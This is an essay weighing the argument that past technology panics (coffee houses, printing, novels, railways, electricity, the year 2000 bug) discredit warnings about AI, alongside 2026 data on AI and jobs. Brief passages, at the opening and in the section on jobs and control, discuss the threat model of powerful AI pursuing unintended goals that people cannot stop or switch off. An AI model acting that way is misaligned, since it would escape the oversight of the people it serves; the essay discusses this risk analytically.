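Wiener's warning about control was different. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he discussed a program by the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel that had learned to play draughts better than Samuel himself. Wiener argued that if people use a machine that they can't effectively interfere with once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Samuel published a rebuttal in the same journal, insisting that a machine has no will and that its conclusions follow from what people put into it. But Wiener's argument did not require the machine to have a will. His concern, which no machine in 1960 was powerful enough to test, was that people would put in the wrong purpose and the machine would pursue it too fast for them to stop it.

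### AI and jobs in late 2026

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, according to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a study of young workers.

So far there is no sign of mass unemployment in the United States. Berger (2026) notes in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that the unemployment rate fell to 4.03 per cent in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025, although payrolls also shrank by 6,000. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that he expected AI to have displaced more people by now.

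Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI from May 2023 to October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*), or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1 per cent of their workers every month (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*), or roughly 1.6 million people.

Goldman's count could be too low because it misses hiring freezes and workers who leave and aren't replaced. It could also be too high because it relies on companies' own explanations, and Andreessen, for one, thinks they use AI as an excuse for cuts they wanted to make anyway. A separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas gives reason to doubt those explanations. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. A change in AI's abilities can't explain a drop that large in five months,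 so these figures must depend heavily on when companies announce cuts and what reason they give.

Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. New demand is creating new work, much as the sceptics' theory predicts. But Lichtenberg points out that the work ends when the building is finished, and that a laid-off graphic designer can't easily become an electrician.

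Reduced hiring may be hiding a larger effect. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit for retraining workers, reported in November that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the trend of 2005–19 had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired. *Time*'s experts had a similar worry in 1961.

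The report can't show how many of those jobs are missing because of AI. The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree as other possible causes. White-collar employment has been falling since April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies can have reorganised their work around it. RAISE US also has ties to the industry, since its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*.

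The best evidence that AI is already reducing employment for some people comes from payroll records covering millions of American workers. The August 2026 version of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses these records up to June 2026, reports no widespread displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed occupations. The gap has widened steadily for a year and comes mainly from reduced hiring. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do their tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly helps people do their work.

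One would expect this pattern if AI were the cause, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms or control for interest rates. But it weakens when they control for education, part of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. They call their results early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the effect in unemployment instead. They chose June to August 2026 because new graduates look for work in the summer, and they thought this might be the first year that enough employers used AI for the effect to show. Graduates aged 22 to 25 had no unusual rise in unemployment compared with earlier summers, or with older graduates and young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included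 people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

These two studies don't necessarily conflict. A graduate who can't get a programming job and goes to work in a hospital has left an exposed occupation without becoming unemployed. For the economy, this is the replacement process working as it should, though the graduate may be paid less. A survey may also include too few recent graduates to detect a modest change.

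Other signs are mixed. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Job openings rose that month in finance and professional services, two of the fields that seem most vulnerable. But Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that Goldman's August research found AI's drag on hiring "clearly visible", though only in a few industries, and that by late October the bank was warning that it had spread to finance, telecoms and administrative services. Official statistics may also be slow to count the jobs that AI creates, because they struggle to capture work that emerges from new technologies, according to Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs*.

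*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman describes the wave of AI layoffs as delayed and expects employers to keep hiring and firing few people for one more year. Forecasters of mass unemployment have long said that it is delayed, so it is useful that this forecast gives a date.

### Jobs and control

The failed predictions of mass unemployment are the strongest record that risk sceptics have. They span two centuries, can be checked against government unemployment figures, and economists can explain why unemployment did not stay high. People should therefore start out doubtful of new forecasts of mass unemployment, including those from heads of AI companies. That doubt should be limited to lasting unemployment across a whole country, because particular trades have suffered terribly, as the handloom weavers did. The young people in the payroll study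 may be going through a milder version of this.

The record of failed forecasts of mass unemployment is much less useful for judging the fear of losing control of AI. Those forecasts failed because prices and spending tend to offset job losses. Cheaper goods leave customers with money to spend on other things, and other employers can hire the workers who were displaced. No similar process makes a powerful AI system pursue the goals its builders intended, or lets them switch it off.

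The historical record on jobs also comes entirely from machines that left plenty of work for people. The most serious warnings about losing control of AI concern systems that would surpass people at nearly everything, including planning and persuasion. If nobody builds such systems, those warnings will not come true, and employment will probably recover as it has before. If somebody does, people will lose the advantage that has kept them in work for two hundred years, and the record will no longer be a good guide even to jobs.

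## Coffee, print and novels

People mostly feared what coffee houses, books and novels would do to morals, minds and loyalty to the king. That makes these fears harder to check than a forecast of mass unemployment, which anyone can compare with official figures. They are also at the centre of the best-known exchange over the argument from past panics, which began with a thread about coffee.

### The coffee thread

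Around the start of 2024, the technology writer Daniel Jeffries posted a Twitter thread comparing the backlash against AI with the one against coffee. *AI #45*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, reprints much of the thread and says it had more than 800,000 views. Jeffries wrote that kings and queens shut coffee houses as breeding grounds for revolution, and that leaders in parts of the Islamic world attacked coffee as an intoxicant no different from alcohol. In *Yann LeCun Tweets*, a collection of his posts, LeCun shares the thread with the comment "Who knew that coffee destroyed the fabric of society". He also shares a newspaper's 1910 complaint that free public libraries were almost as great a menace as opium joints, and a 1955 claim that abolishing the typewriter would lessen the threat of war.

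Jeffries also argued that people born after a technology becomes established don't see it as technology at all, and that a child today thinks no more about a refrigerator than about a tree. If this happens with every successful invention, only people who are alive when it arrives find it frightening, and their fear is a sign that it is new, not that it is dangerous. He thought this had already begun with AI, since his stepmother used it to help with her writing and a friend's five-year-old daughter made up stories with it.

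This explains well how people get used to things, but they get used to dangerous things in the same way. Children born in the 1940s grew up with leaded petrol and saw nothing odd in it. One reply to the thread mentioned Radithor, a bottled radium drink that Americans once bought for their health. It killed the industrialist Eben Byers in 1932. Yudkowsky replied with an analogy in which a parent asks an engineer whether his new bridge is safe, and the engineer says that fearing the bridge is like fearing coffee. A good engineer would show the parent the design and the calculations.

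### Alexander's reply

In his reply, Alexander tries to find an interpretation of the coffee argument that works. The reply also came out as the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024).

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander first considers two general principles. The first is that most technologies turn out well, but people who argue this way also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. The second is that prophets of doom are always wrong. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) has since made a similar point, with a list that runs from nuclear war and pollution through overpopulation and global warming to AI. Alexander objects to the second principle because many of these prophets predicted mass death rather than the end of the world, and the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS did cause mass death.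 One of his readers knew somebody who would object that nobody had predicted those disasters far enough ahead. Neither principle explains the coffee example, since nobody expected coffee to kill millions.

Without a principle connecting past fears about coffee to present fears about AI, the coffee argument has the same form as his parody, which draws a conclusion about AI from one person's mistake about halibut. The parody is a little unfair. Coffee and AI both alarmed people when they were new, so coffee, unlike halibut, belongs to a reference class that might be relevant.

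Alexander then notes that his own side argues the same way. He had once liked an argument by the AI critic Stuart Russell, who recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before a colleague worked out how to make one. Put unkindly, Russell's argument is that experts once wrongly called something impossible, so superintelligent AI is possible. Alexander then tests both arguments together.

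He considers whether past panics might be existence proofs, meaning examples that show something can happen. One example is enough to refute a person who is 100 per cent certain, but few people are. It need not make people less confident, since you can be very confident that your lottery ticket will lose even though somebody won last week.

The coffee example might also remind readers of many other cases, such as the panics over marijuana and video games. But this is useful only if false alarms outnumber cases of too little worry, which, as Alexander says, nobody has shown. The same applies to Russell's example, since experts also said that perpetual motion was impossible, and they were right.

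Finally, Alexander asks whether the coffee example could be a small piece of evidence among many, just as Russia's good tanks are a small piece of evidence that it will win the war in Ukraine. He thinks this depends on how the speaker found the example. If a hundred things matter in a war between well-matched armies, each side will be better at some of them, so anyone who looks for a Russian advantage will find one. A comparison picked at random would be slightly stronger evidence.

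Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that 80 per cent or 40 per cent of past alarms were false. If she picks one past alarm at random and it proves false, she should now think 80 per cent twice as likely as 40, because that result is twice as likely if the true figure is 80 per cent. But if a sceptic searched for a false alarm and found the one about coffee, she should stay undecided, because he would have found one in either case. Alexander adds that even a random pick would matter little, since we have much better evidence about whether a given thing is dangerous.

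He ends by admitting that he still doesn't know what people who use the coffee argument are thinking. One Astral Codex Ten reader suggested it was an argument for distrusting experts, but another pointed out that coffee's opponents in the story were kings, queens and alcohol sellers. A third proposed a rule of thumb, that most threats come to nothing when the people promoting them stand to gain from being believed. That rule is sensible for sales pitches, and it is probably the best version of what Jeffries had in mind. To apply it to AI, though, a sceptic has to look at who is giving the warnings today and what they gain, which the history of coffee can't show.

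In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, Collins and Collins try to identify what accurate predictions of doom have in common, and emphasise that people with legitimate concerns offer practical solutions. That test would count Charles II of England's concern about coffee houses as legitimate, because he offered the practical solution of closing them.

### Coffee houses and revolution

Alexander's last point, in a footnote on Astral Codex Ten, is that the kings and queens were right to worry about coffee houses. He writes that people who organised in them contributed to both the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which removed James II from the English throne, and the French Revolution.

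Charles II, James's brother, announced in December 1675 that he would close England's coffee houses, complaining that people used them to spread false and scandalous reports about his government. The outcry made him back down within a fortnight, before the ban took effect. In a reply reprinted in *AI #45*, the AI researcher David Dalrymple, known online as Davidad, argues that Charles correctly saw how his enemies could exploit this new flow of information. Thirteen years later, English lords invited the Dutch ruler William of Orange to invade.

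The French case is clearer. On 12 July 1789 the journalist Camille Desmoulins climbed on a table outside the Café de Foy in Paris and called the crowd to arms, and two days later Parisians stormed the Bastille. In England, Charles was still king when he died in 1685. Coffee houses helped James's opponents share news and arguments, but they did not decide the outcome. Seven prominent men sent William a secret letter, and he arrived with an army. The rulers were partly right, because coffee houses did help people organise against them, but a king with loyal subjects and a better army could probably have withstood that.

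Claims that coffee damages the body have held up less well. A London pamphlet of 1674, probably a satire, complained that coffee made men impotent. Most modern research on moderate coffee drinking is reassuring, but *AI #45* says that coffee does more harm than good because people who drink it borrow energy from the next day.

### Plato on writing

The oldest example on most lists comes from Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, written around 370 BC. Socrates tells a story in which an Egyptian god offers a king the art of writing. The king objects that it will make learners forgetful, because they will rely on written marks and stop using their memories.

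This seems to have been largely correct. In the 1930s the American scholars Milman Parry and Albert Lord studied singers in Yugoslavia, many of whom could not read. One of them, Avdo Međedović, produced an epic of more than 12,000 lines. He composed it as he went along from stock phrases and scenes, rather than learning it word for word. Lord believed that singers lost this ability once they started to learn songs from printed books.

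Plato predicted that writing would lead people to memorise less, and it did. He presumably thought writing had its uses too, since he wrote the objection down. A reader who commented on the Transformer essay says that Plato was wrong about writing. That is fair if it means that writing has done far more good than harm, since nobody could have built up modern medicine by word of mouth, but this is a judgement about whether writing was worth the loss of memorisation, which is separate from whether the prediction was correct.

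### Print in Venice and Istanbul

In the early 1470s Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe on the island of Murano, complained to the Doge of Venice about the new printing presses. Transformer separates his two grievances. As a monk, he was shocked that printers sold erotic writing so cheaply that anyone could buy it, and that even young girls were learning sinfulness from the Roman poet Ovid. Monasteries like his also earned a good deal of money by copying manuscripts, and as a scribe he complained that printers were guzzling wine while the Italian writer lived "like a beast in a stall".

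The Doge ignored him, and both things de Strata feared happened. Venice became one of the largest printing centres in Europe, and over the following decades the presses took most of the scribes' ordinary work. Erotic books became easy to buy. De Strata was right about what printers would sell, and his warning may seem laughable now only because we don't mind girls reading Ovid.

In Lex Clips' *Why the Ottoman empire banned the printing press* (2024), an excerpt from a podcast interview, Yann LeCun says that printing led to about 200 years of religious conflict, because people read the Bible for themselves and found that they disagreed with their priests. The Thirty Years' War alone killed several million people, though the ambitions of princes were also a major cause. LeCun also says that the Catholic Church disliked the press, but the Church bought a lot of printing in the press's early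 years. Gutenberg was printing indulgences, certificates that remitted punishment for sins, by 1454.

LeCun's argument about print is much better than the one about coffee, because he admits that the harm was terrible and argues that science, democracy and the Enlightenment were worth it. Most people would agree with him, but they benefit from printed books and didn't live through the wars. The case is also a problem for anybody who judges a technology by the complaints against it. De Strata was worried about people reading Ovid, so a Venetian who dismissed his complaint in 1475 would have learned nothing about the wars.

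LeCun has also used print to defend AI. In a TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*, he said that both let people with bad intentions spread misinformation, but that the benefits are so great that society might want to live with the risk. He accepted that anyone who believes the risk is existential can't reason this way, because nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits. He called that belief "a big jump" and saw no such risk in AI systems at the time.

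LeCun's other example is the Ottoman Empire, which he says banned printing in Arabic for 200 years while allowing it in Latin and Hebrew. On Lex Clips he says he had assumed the rulers wanted to control religion, until Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, told him they were also protecting a powerful guild of calligraphers. He then asks whom we would be protecting if we banned AI.

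The history is less certain than LeCun makes it sound. Jewish refugees were printing Hebrew books in Istanbul by the 1490s, while the first Ottoman press for Turkish books in Arabic script opened only in the 1720s. But the usual evidence for a ban is two decrees, from 1485 and 1515, that nobody has been able to produce. The historian Kathryn Schwartz, in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), found little to support the story. Readers may simply have preferred manuscripts, in which case the delay is not evidence of the harm a ban does. If the calligraphers did keep the press out, LeCun has a good example of a trade that protected itself to everyone else's detriment, which is roughly what de Strata wanted for the scribes of Venice.

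### Novels

Orben describes eighteenth-century fears of "reading addiction" and "reading mania", which people linked to immorality and reckless behaviour. In 1774 Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero kills himself over a hopeless love, and Leipzig soon banned it for fear that readers would copy him. The evidence that many did is weak. But in 1974 the sociologist David Phillips found that suicides rose after front-page newspaper stories about suicide, and many newspapers now follow guidelines for reporting them. The critics of *Werther* probably overestimated the danger but were right that it could exist.

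A century later Americans worried about dime novels, which were cheap adventure stories. Pessimists Archive's *Too Much Too Much* quotes a *New York Times* report about a boy from a good family who "yearned to be a bandit". This is the weakest form of the panic over novels, and sceptics are right to mock it, because a boy who wants to be a bandit will naturally buy stories about bandits.

Other critics thought love stories would make young women unwilling to marry the men their parents chose. Over the next two centuries, parents in Europe and America did lose most of their say over whom their daughters married, though novels can't have been the main cause. The historian Lynn Hunt argues in *Inventing Human Rights* (2007) that novels also taught readers to sympathise with people of lower rank, such as servants. A strict father in 1760 would have regarded both changes as moral corruption.

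### "The Doomers Were Right"

*The Doomers Were Right*, a 2025 essay by the blogger algon33, argues that most of the warnings in the sceptics' favourite examples came true. It says that coffee houses bred revolution, machines put textile workers out of work, and books made people memorise less. The essay adds that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, and that divorce soared once it became easier and less shameful.

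But algon33 considers most of these changes worthwhile and doesn't conclude that people should have stopped them. The old critics also tended to exaggerate. They predicted the ruin of society when they could have predicted just that coffee houses would attract rebels.

Some of the essay's claims are exaggerated too. About 38 per cent of American adults read a novel or short story in 2022, down from 45 per cent ten years earlier, according to the National Endowment for the Arts. People are reading less, but these figures don't show that they have lost the ability. The American divorce rate more than doubled between 1960 and 1981, from 2.2 to 5.3 per 1,000 people, but had fallen to 2.4 by 2022, partly because fewer people marry. Laws can also change after behaviour does, so a warning may come true without the new law causing it.

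The essay's scoring is generous as well. In the 1980s some American parents feared that the game Dungeons & Dragons would lead children to worship the devil. Hardly any did, but algon33 treats the fear as partly confirmed because nobody now minds a hero who is a devil or an orc. By that standard, very few warnings would ever fail. algon33 has also picked successful warnings, much as Pessimists Archive picks failed ones. A handful of successes can refute the claim that critics of new things are always wrong, but not that they are usually wrong.

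The essay also has little bearing on the gravest fears about AI. Most of its examples are warnings that customs would decay or skills would disappear. Even if all these warnings came true, people who predict the decline of manners may have a quite different track record from people who predict human extinction.

### Why each new medium starts the alarm again

In *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler (2023) tested whether people keep blaming the latest invention because they did not grow up with it. In December 2019 they gave 1,500 American adults a list of 24 technologies and social changes, and asked which ones were contributing to the decline of today's youth and which ones they had grown up with. People were 56 per cent more likely to blame something if they had not grown up with it. The older items on the list had once alarmed people too, but few respondents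 still blamed them.

| Item | Share of American adults who blamed it |
|---|---|
| Social media | 72.9% |
| Video games at home | 46.9% |
| Television | 31.0% |
| Films | 14.1% |
| Radio | 5.3% |
| Novels | 2.1% |
| Jazz | 1.5% |

This is some of the best evidence for the psychological version of the argument from past panics. The effect of familiarity also appeared among the 63 people with doctorates. But it shrank by more than half when the researchers accounted for some items worrying everybody more than others. They also told people in the question that children appeared to be in decline, which invited them to look for something to blame. Protzko and Schooler say they did not test whether any of these things is harmful. The effect could just as easily come from familiarity making people complacent about real dangers as from novelty making them nervous about imaginary ones.

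Orben's explanation focuses more on scientists, who start from scratch with each new medium, while politicians and the public don't wait for their findings. Orben describes an American task force that concluded that violence on television was a major contributor to violent behaviour, although important earlier studies had found that television did not make children more aggressive. In 1989 an editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* urged professionals not to play down television's influence merely because the research lacked clear statistical proof.

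*Psychology needs to get tired of winning* quotes Orben's warning that psychology may become an accomplice in the cycle of technology panics. It similarly criticizes psychologists who declared a mental health crisis during the COVID pandemic, although most people cope well even under severe stress.

In Grady and Castro's four stages, fear fades because the public can see that many of the harms will not happen. Orben thinks that evidence never settles the matter and that society starts to worry about something newer. Pessimists Archive cites her cycle but changes the ending, so that after years of study "we discover novel reading isn't harmful to children". If Orben is right, people mostly stopped asking whether the old fears were justified. That is a problem for the second premise of the argument from past panics, which requires those fears to have proved false, because a fear can disappear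 without being disproved.

### How changed values make old fears look silly

People's idea of harm also changes. In an exchange on Astral Codex Ten, one reader argued that the young really have been getting worse for thousands of years, by the standards of each generation before them. Another replied that today's children are taller, healthier and better read than almost any before them, and that popular morality changes almost at random. On that view, an eighteenth-century Catholic who travelled back to ancient Thebes would find it as depraved as an ancient Athenian who travelled forward would find us.

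A warning about morals can be accurate and still look foolish later, because the people judging it grew up with the change and like it. De Strata warned that girls would read Ovid, and they did. A collector of past panics would call this a false alarm, although by our standards De Strata was wrong only in thinking that it mattered. Even algon33 says only that the changes were worthwhile "in my view", and suspects that the ancients would pity us because we no longer recite poetry or sing together.

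A sceptic can answer that our values have improved. We can compare societies where women read with societies where they don't, which de Strata could not do. Plato might have changed his mind about writing if he had seen a modern library. Later generations sometimes approve of a change because they know more about it, and sometimes because they have never known anything else. Telling which is true requires an argument about the particular change.

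The same doubt applies to worries about AI that fade. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* suggests that some present concerns may subside with familiarity, as fears for privacy did after portable cameras arrived. But people can stop worrying about privacy because they have found ways to protect it, or because they no longer expect any. Jeffries may be right that a child born today will one day wonder what the fuss over AI was about, but that child might also have lost something her grandparents valued and not miss it.

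Fears of physical disaster are easier to judge in hindsight than fears that reading Ovid would corrupt girls' morals, because the values behind them have changed less. People object to being crushed, burned or poisoned about as much as they did two hundred years ago.

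## Trains, electricity, the year 2000 bug and the Large Hadron Collider

Sarah Guo, founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, said on a panel about AI at the 2024 DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference, that fears of disaster were "quite typical". She said people had once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world.

If Guo is right, sceptics have a precedent for the gravest warnings about AI as well as for the milder ones. A month later, the writer Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who is worried about AI, tried to check the claim by looking for anyone who had credibly predicted that trains or electricity would destroy the world. She found nobody. She admits that she spent only a few hours on the search, that she found roughly what she expected, and that Guo was making an offhand remark. Some preacher probably did predict that steam engines would end the world,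 but that would be a weak precedent for a warning from engineers.

People did fear trains and electricity for other reasons, some of them good.

### Railway nerves

Harrington writes in *The Neuroses of the Railway* that opponents of the railways felt that trains were unnatural, and at odds with the countryside, settled communities, and the human mind and body. Scientific American's *Wear of the System by Railway Traveling* mentions a suspicion that the speed of express trains was bad for the mind.

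The London medical journal *The Lancet* set up a commission to investigate. *Influence of Railway Traveling upon Public Health*, an extract published in June 1862, explains that the jolting made passengers' back muscles work throughout the journey, while the noise and the rapidly passing scenery tired their ears and eyes. One physician, Forbes Winslow, had spent a summer commuting some fifty miles from the coast. He found that everyone slept best on Saturday nights, when they had no train to catch the next morning. Another doctor put cotton wool in his ears and had fewer headaches. The commission wanted the companies to improve the hard wooden benches in third class, where more than half of all passengers sat.

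Most of this is sensible and would be familiar to any commuter. The commission's worst mistake was to suggest that thousands of small jolts could injure the brain and spine. Its doctors thought that mild concussion could start a disease that stayed hidden for a long time and ended in paralysis.

Some crash survivors had no visible injury but couldn't sleep or concentrate, and they sued the railway companies. In 1866 the surgeon John Erichsen argued that a collision could inflame the spinal cord without damaging the bones around it, a condition that became known as railway spine. Herbert Page, a surgeon employed by two railway companies, replied in 1883 that the main cause was fright. Davidson's *Herbert William Page and the railway spine controversy* describes how Page's view gradually won acceptance and Erichsen came to accept that the mind played a part. In 1892 a reviewer of Page's next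 book, *Railway Injuries*, wrote that other doctors generally agreed with Page.

Page was mostly right, although his employers stood to save money if he was. But the patients really were ill. Davidson thinks Page's description resembles what doctors now call post-traumatic stress disorder. Charles Dickens, who survived a derailment in 1865, remained anxious about travel for the rest of his life. Erichsen was wrong about the spine, but he correctly claimed that a passenger could walk away from a crash with lasting harm.

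A sceptic's best railway example is the "railway madman", a passenger supposedly driven to violence by the motion of the train. History Facts' *People thought trains would cause "railway madmen"* recounts that doctors discussed how to identify such a man before he attacked, and that the scare later faded for no obvious reason. Milne-Smith's *On the trail of madness* treats it as a small media panic. Even in this case, passengers had some reason to be nervous. Most British carriages had no corridor, so a person shut in a compartment with a violent stranger, mad or not, could not get away before the next station. After a robber murdered a banker on a London train in 1864, Parliament required trains on longer runs to give passengers a way to alert the guard.

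People who simply feared crashes were right. In May 1842 an axle broke on a train from Versailles to Paris, and the carriages piled up and caught fire. At least 52 people died, many of them because the company had locked the doors. The French then stopped locking passengers in, and engineers began to study how metal cracks under repeated strain. In Britain, railway inspectors spent years urging companies to fit automatic brakes to every passenger train. Parliament did not make such brakes compulsory until 1889, less than three months after a runaway train near Armagh killed 80 people, many of them children on a Sunday school outing.

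### Stories that nobody can trace

The most quotable medical warning about trains is probably fictitious. Around 1835, when Germany's first steam railway opened between Nuremberg and Fürth, a royal medical board in Bavaria supposedly declared that rapid motion would give passengers *delirium furiosum*, a raving madness. The board supposedly thought that just seeing a speeding train could cause it, and asked for fences at least six feet high on both sides of the track. The 1986 Los Angeles Times article *70 Nations Building Train Projects* repeated part of this as fact.

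*Expertise Lost* (Joerges, 1994), a partly satirical article, traced the citations for the warning. Historians had copied it from one another and from collections of documents, including one from 1912 that gave no source. The first historian to use it was Heinrich von Treitschke, a champion of Prussia, who was mocking the southern German states. Hitler used it in *Mein Kampf* to mock experts.

A historian expressed doubts about the story in 1920. Several researchers then searched the Bavarian archives without finding the document, and the transport archive in Nuremberg eventually concluded that it had never existed. A book for the railway's 150th anniversary suggests that the source may have been a barber, licensed as a "second class healer", who said that steam and speed would make people ill and that merely watching a train could cause vertigo. If the story began with him, his warning came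 to be attributed to a royal medical board over a century of retelling.

In another popular story, Victorians believed that a woman's uterus would fly out of her body on a train travelling at 50 miles an hour. Mental Floss' *Early Trains Were Thought to Make Women’s Uteruses Fly Out* relies on a modern interview with the anthropologist Genevieve Bell and cites no Victorian source. In an online discussion, *Women Traveling at 60mph Will See Their Uterus Fly Out?*, the closest evidence people found was advice that a woman who set out by sea or rail the day before her period might miss it.

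Doctors did worry about women on trains, but their concerns were more ordinary. In *Effects of Railroad Travel upon the Health of Women* (1872), Van De Warker wrote that women got off long-distance trains "haggard and weary" and needed up to a day's rest. He held the condescending view that women were especially prone to nervous shock, but added that nervous men also suffered badly.

According to Hooniverse's *Thursday Trivia*, a column on a motoring site, there is no record that the scientific writer Dionysius Lardner held the opinion attributed to him that passengers on fast trains would suffocate. But when the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel planned a long sloping railway tunnel at Box, in Wiltshire, Lardner wrongly warned Parliament that a train whose brakes failed inside it would reach 120 miles an hour and break up. Brunel pointed out that Lardner had forgotten friction and air resistance.

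Lardner's warning about the tunnel is a better example for sceptics than any of the legends, because he was a well-known expert and he was wrong. But Brunel refuted him by finding the error in his calculation, not by observing that people always fear new things.

### Electric wires and Edison

By the late 1880s, a tangle of telegraph, telephone and street-lamp wires hung over New York. On 11 October 1889 a telegraph lineman named John Feeks was working among them above a busy street near City Hall. Telegraph wires carried a low voltage and should not have been dangerous, but one had touched a high-voltage lighting cable somewhere else in the city. The current killed Feeks at once, and his body hung smouldering in the wires for most of an hour while a lunchtime crowd watched.

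He was one of several people the wires killed in those years. New Yorkers demanded that the companies put their cables underground, as an 1884 law already required. The companies resisted in court and lost, and in December workmen began chopping down the poles. The public had identified a real danger and asked for a reasonable remedy.

The deaths were also useful to Thomas Edison. He sold direct current, which flows one way, at about 110 volts. His rival George Westinghouse sold alternating current, which changes direction many times a second. Its voltage is easy to raise for sending power over long distances and to lower again before the power enters a house, so Westinghouse could reach customers Edison could not. A month after Feeks died, Edison wrote in the *North American Review* that burying high-voltage cables would only move the deaths into manholes and homes. He wanted to prohibit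 alternating currents, calling them "as unnecessary as they are dangerous".

Edison had already lent his laboratory to Harold Brown, an engineer who killed dogs, calves and a horse with alternating current in front of witnesses. Brown then helped New York State obtain Westinghouse generators for the first electric chair, so that the public would associate alternating current with executions. In August 1889 a newspaper published letters from Brown's office showing that Westinghouse's competitors had been helping him.

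Topsy the elephant died at Coney Island in 1903, about ten years after the contest was over, though many accounts, including Hastings-Woodhouse's, count her among the victims of this campaign. Edison's film company recorded her death, but there is no good evidence that he had anything else to do with it.

Edison's warnings about alternating current had some basis. At the same voltage, the alternating current in a modern house is more likely to stop a person's heart than direct current. But Feeks died because of high voltage and bad insulation, and engineers could deal with both. Edison's company merged with a competitor in 1892 to form General Electric, which also sold alternating current.

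So a company can use a real danger to damage a competitor, and people who hear its warning should ask for other evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the parallel with AI is imperfect, because Edison called his rival's product deadly and his own safe, while the heads of AI companies who warn of catastrophe are talking about the kind of product they sell themselves.

### The year 2000 bug

Many early programmers saved scarce computer memory by storing only the last two digits of the year. In 1999, a program calculating the age of somebody born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 99 and correctly get 34. In 2000, it would subtract 65 from 00 and get minus 65. Nobody knew how many programs would fail this way, or how many other systems would fail with them.

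The Canadian consultant Peter de Jager brought the year 2000 bug to wide attention in 1993 with an article called "Doomsday 2000". By the late 1990s some people expected power cuts, bank failures and plane crashes, and a few worried that missiles would launch themselves. Survivalists stocked up on food, and the American government printed extra banknotes in case people rushed to withdraw their savings.

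Estimates of worldwide spending on year 2000 repairs usually fall between $300 billion and $600 billion. The US Commerce Department put the American share at about $100 billion. Programmers searched through old code line by line. They expanded some years to four digits and handled others with a rule, such as reading any number below 30 as a year in the 2000s. Then they set the clocks forward to test whether everything still worked. The United Nations backed a centre that tracked each country's progress, and Russian officers joined American ones in Colorado over the new year so that neither side would mistake a computer fault for a missile attack.

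On 1 January 2000 the lights stayed on. But some things did go wrong:

- About 10,000 card machines in British shops had already failed on 28 December, because they checked dates four days ahead.
- The American military lost information from some of its spy satellites for several hours, apparently because of a faulty repair.
- A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages, and so gave 154 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Nobody noticed until May.

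Pitcher said aircraft stayed in the air because people like him had done their jobs. His explanation relies on the preparedness paradox, also called the prevention paradox, in which the better people do preventive work, the more foolish their warnings seem afterwards.

The paradox is a good reason not to call the bug a false alarm merely because little happened, but it doesn't prove that the alarm was justified. Little would also have happened if the preparations had been unnecessary. The way to test whether they were needed is to look at places that didn't prepare.

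Italy and South Korea started late on the year 2000 bug, and Russia did much less than the United States. The US State Department was worried enough to let families and non-essential staff leave its embassies in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova before the new year. Yet the less prepared countries had hardly more trouble than the well-prepared ones. Many small businesses also waited to fix whatever broke, and few of them suffered for it. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued from this evidence that much of the spending in English-speaking countries had been wasted.

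One fair reply is that Russia depended less on computers than the United States did, so less could go wrong there. Another is that countries everywhere used software that large companies had already repaired, mostly at their own expense. Countries that began late could also learn from others which equipment did not need attention. For example, engineers had spent a great deal of time checking the microchips inside lifts and pumps, most of which turned out not to depend on the year.

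These replies partly explain why the unprepared countries had so little trouble, but probably not fully. The bug was real, and a large bank that had not fixed its programs would have had serious problems in January 2000. But the warnings of general collapse were much too strong, and cautious governments probably paid for a lot of unnecessary checking.

By the end, the experts were calmer than the public. De Jager became fairly optimistic during 1999 and spent New Year's Eve on a flight from Chicago to London. Another difference from AI, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, is that programmers always knew how to fix a two-digit date, whereas researchers do not agree on how to make a superhuman AI do what its builders intend. Everyone also knew in advance that the new year would settle the question.

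### The black hole that did not eat the Earth

The Large Hadron Collider is a 27-kilometre ring-shaped machine that smashes protons together under the border between France and Switzerland. It belongs to CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics. Before it started up in September 2008, some people feared it would create a black hole, an object whose gravity is so strong that not even light can escape, and that the black hole would swallow the Earth.

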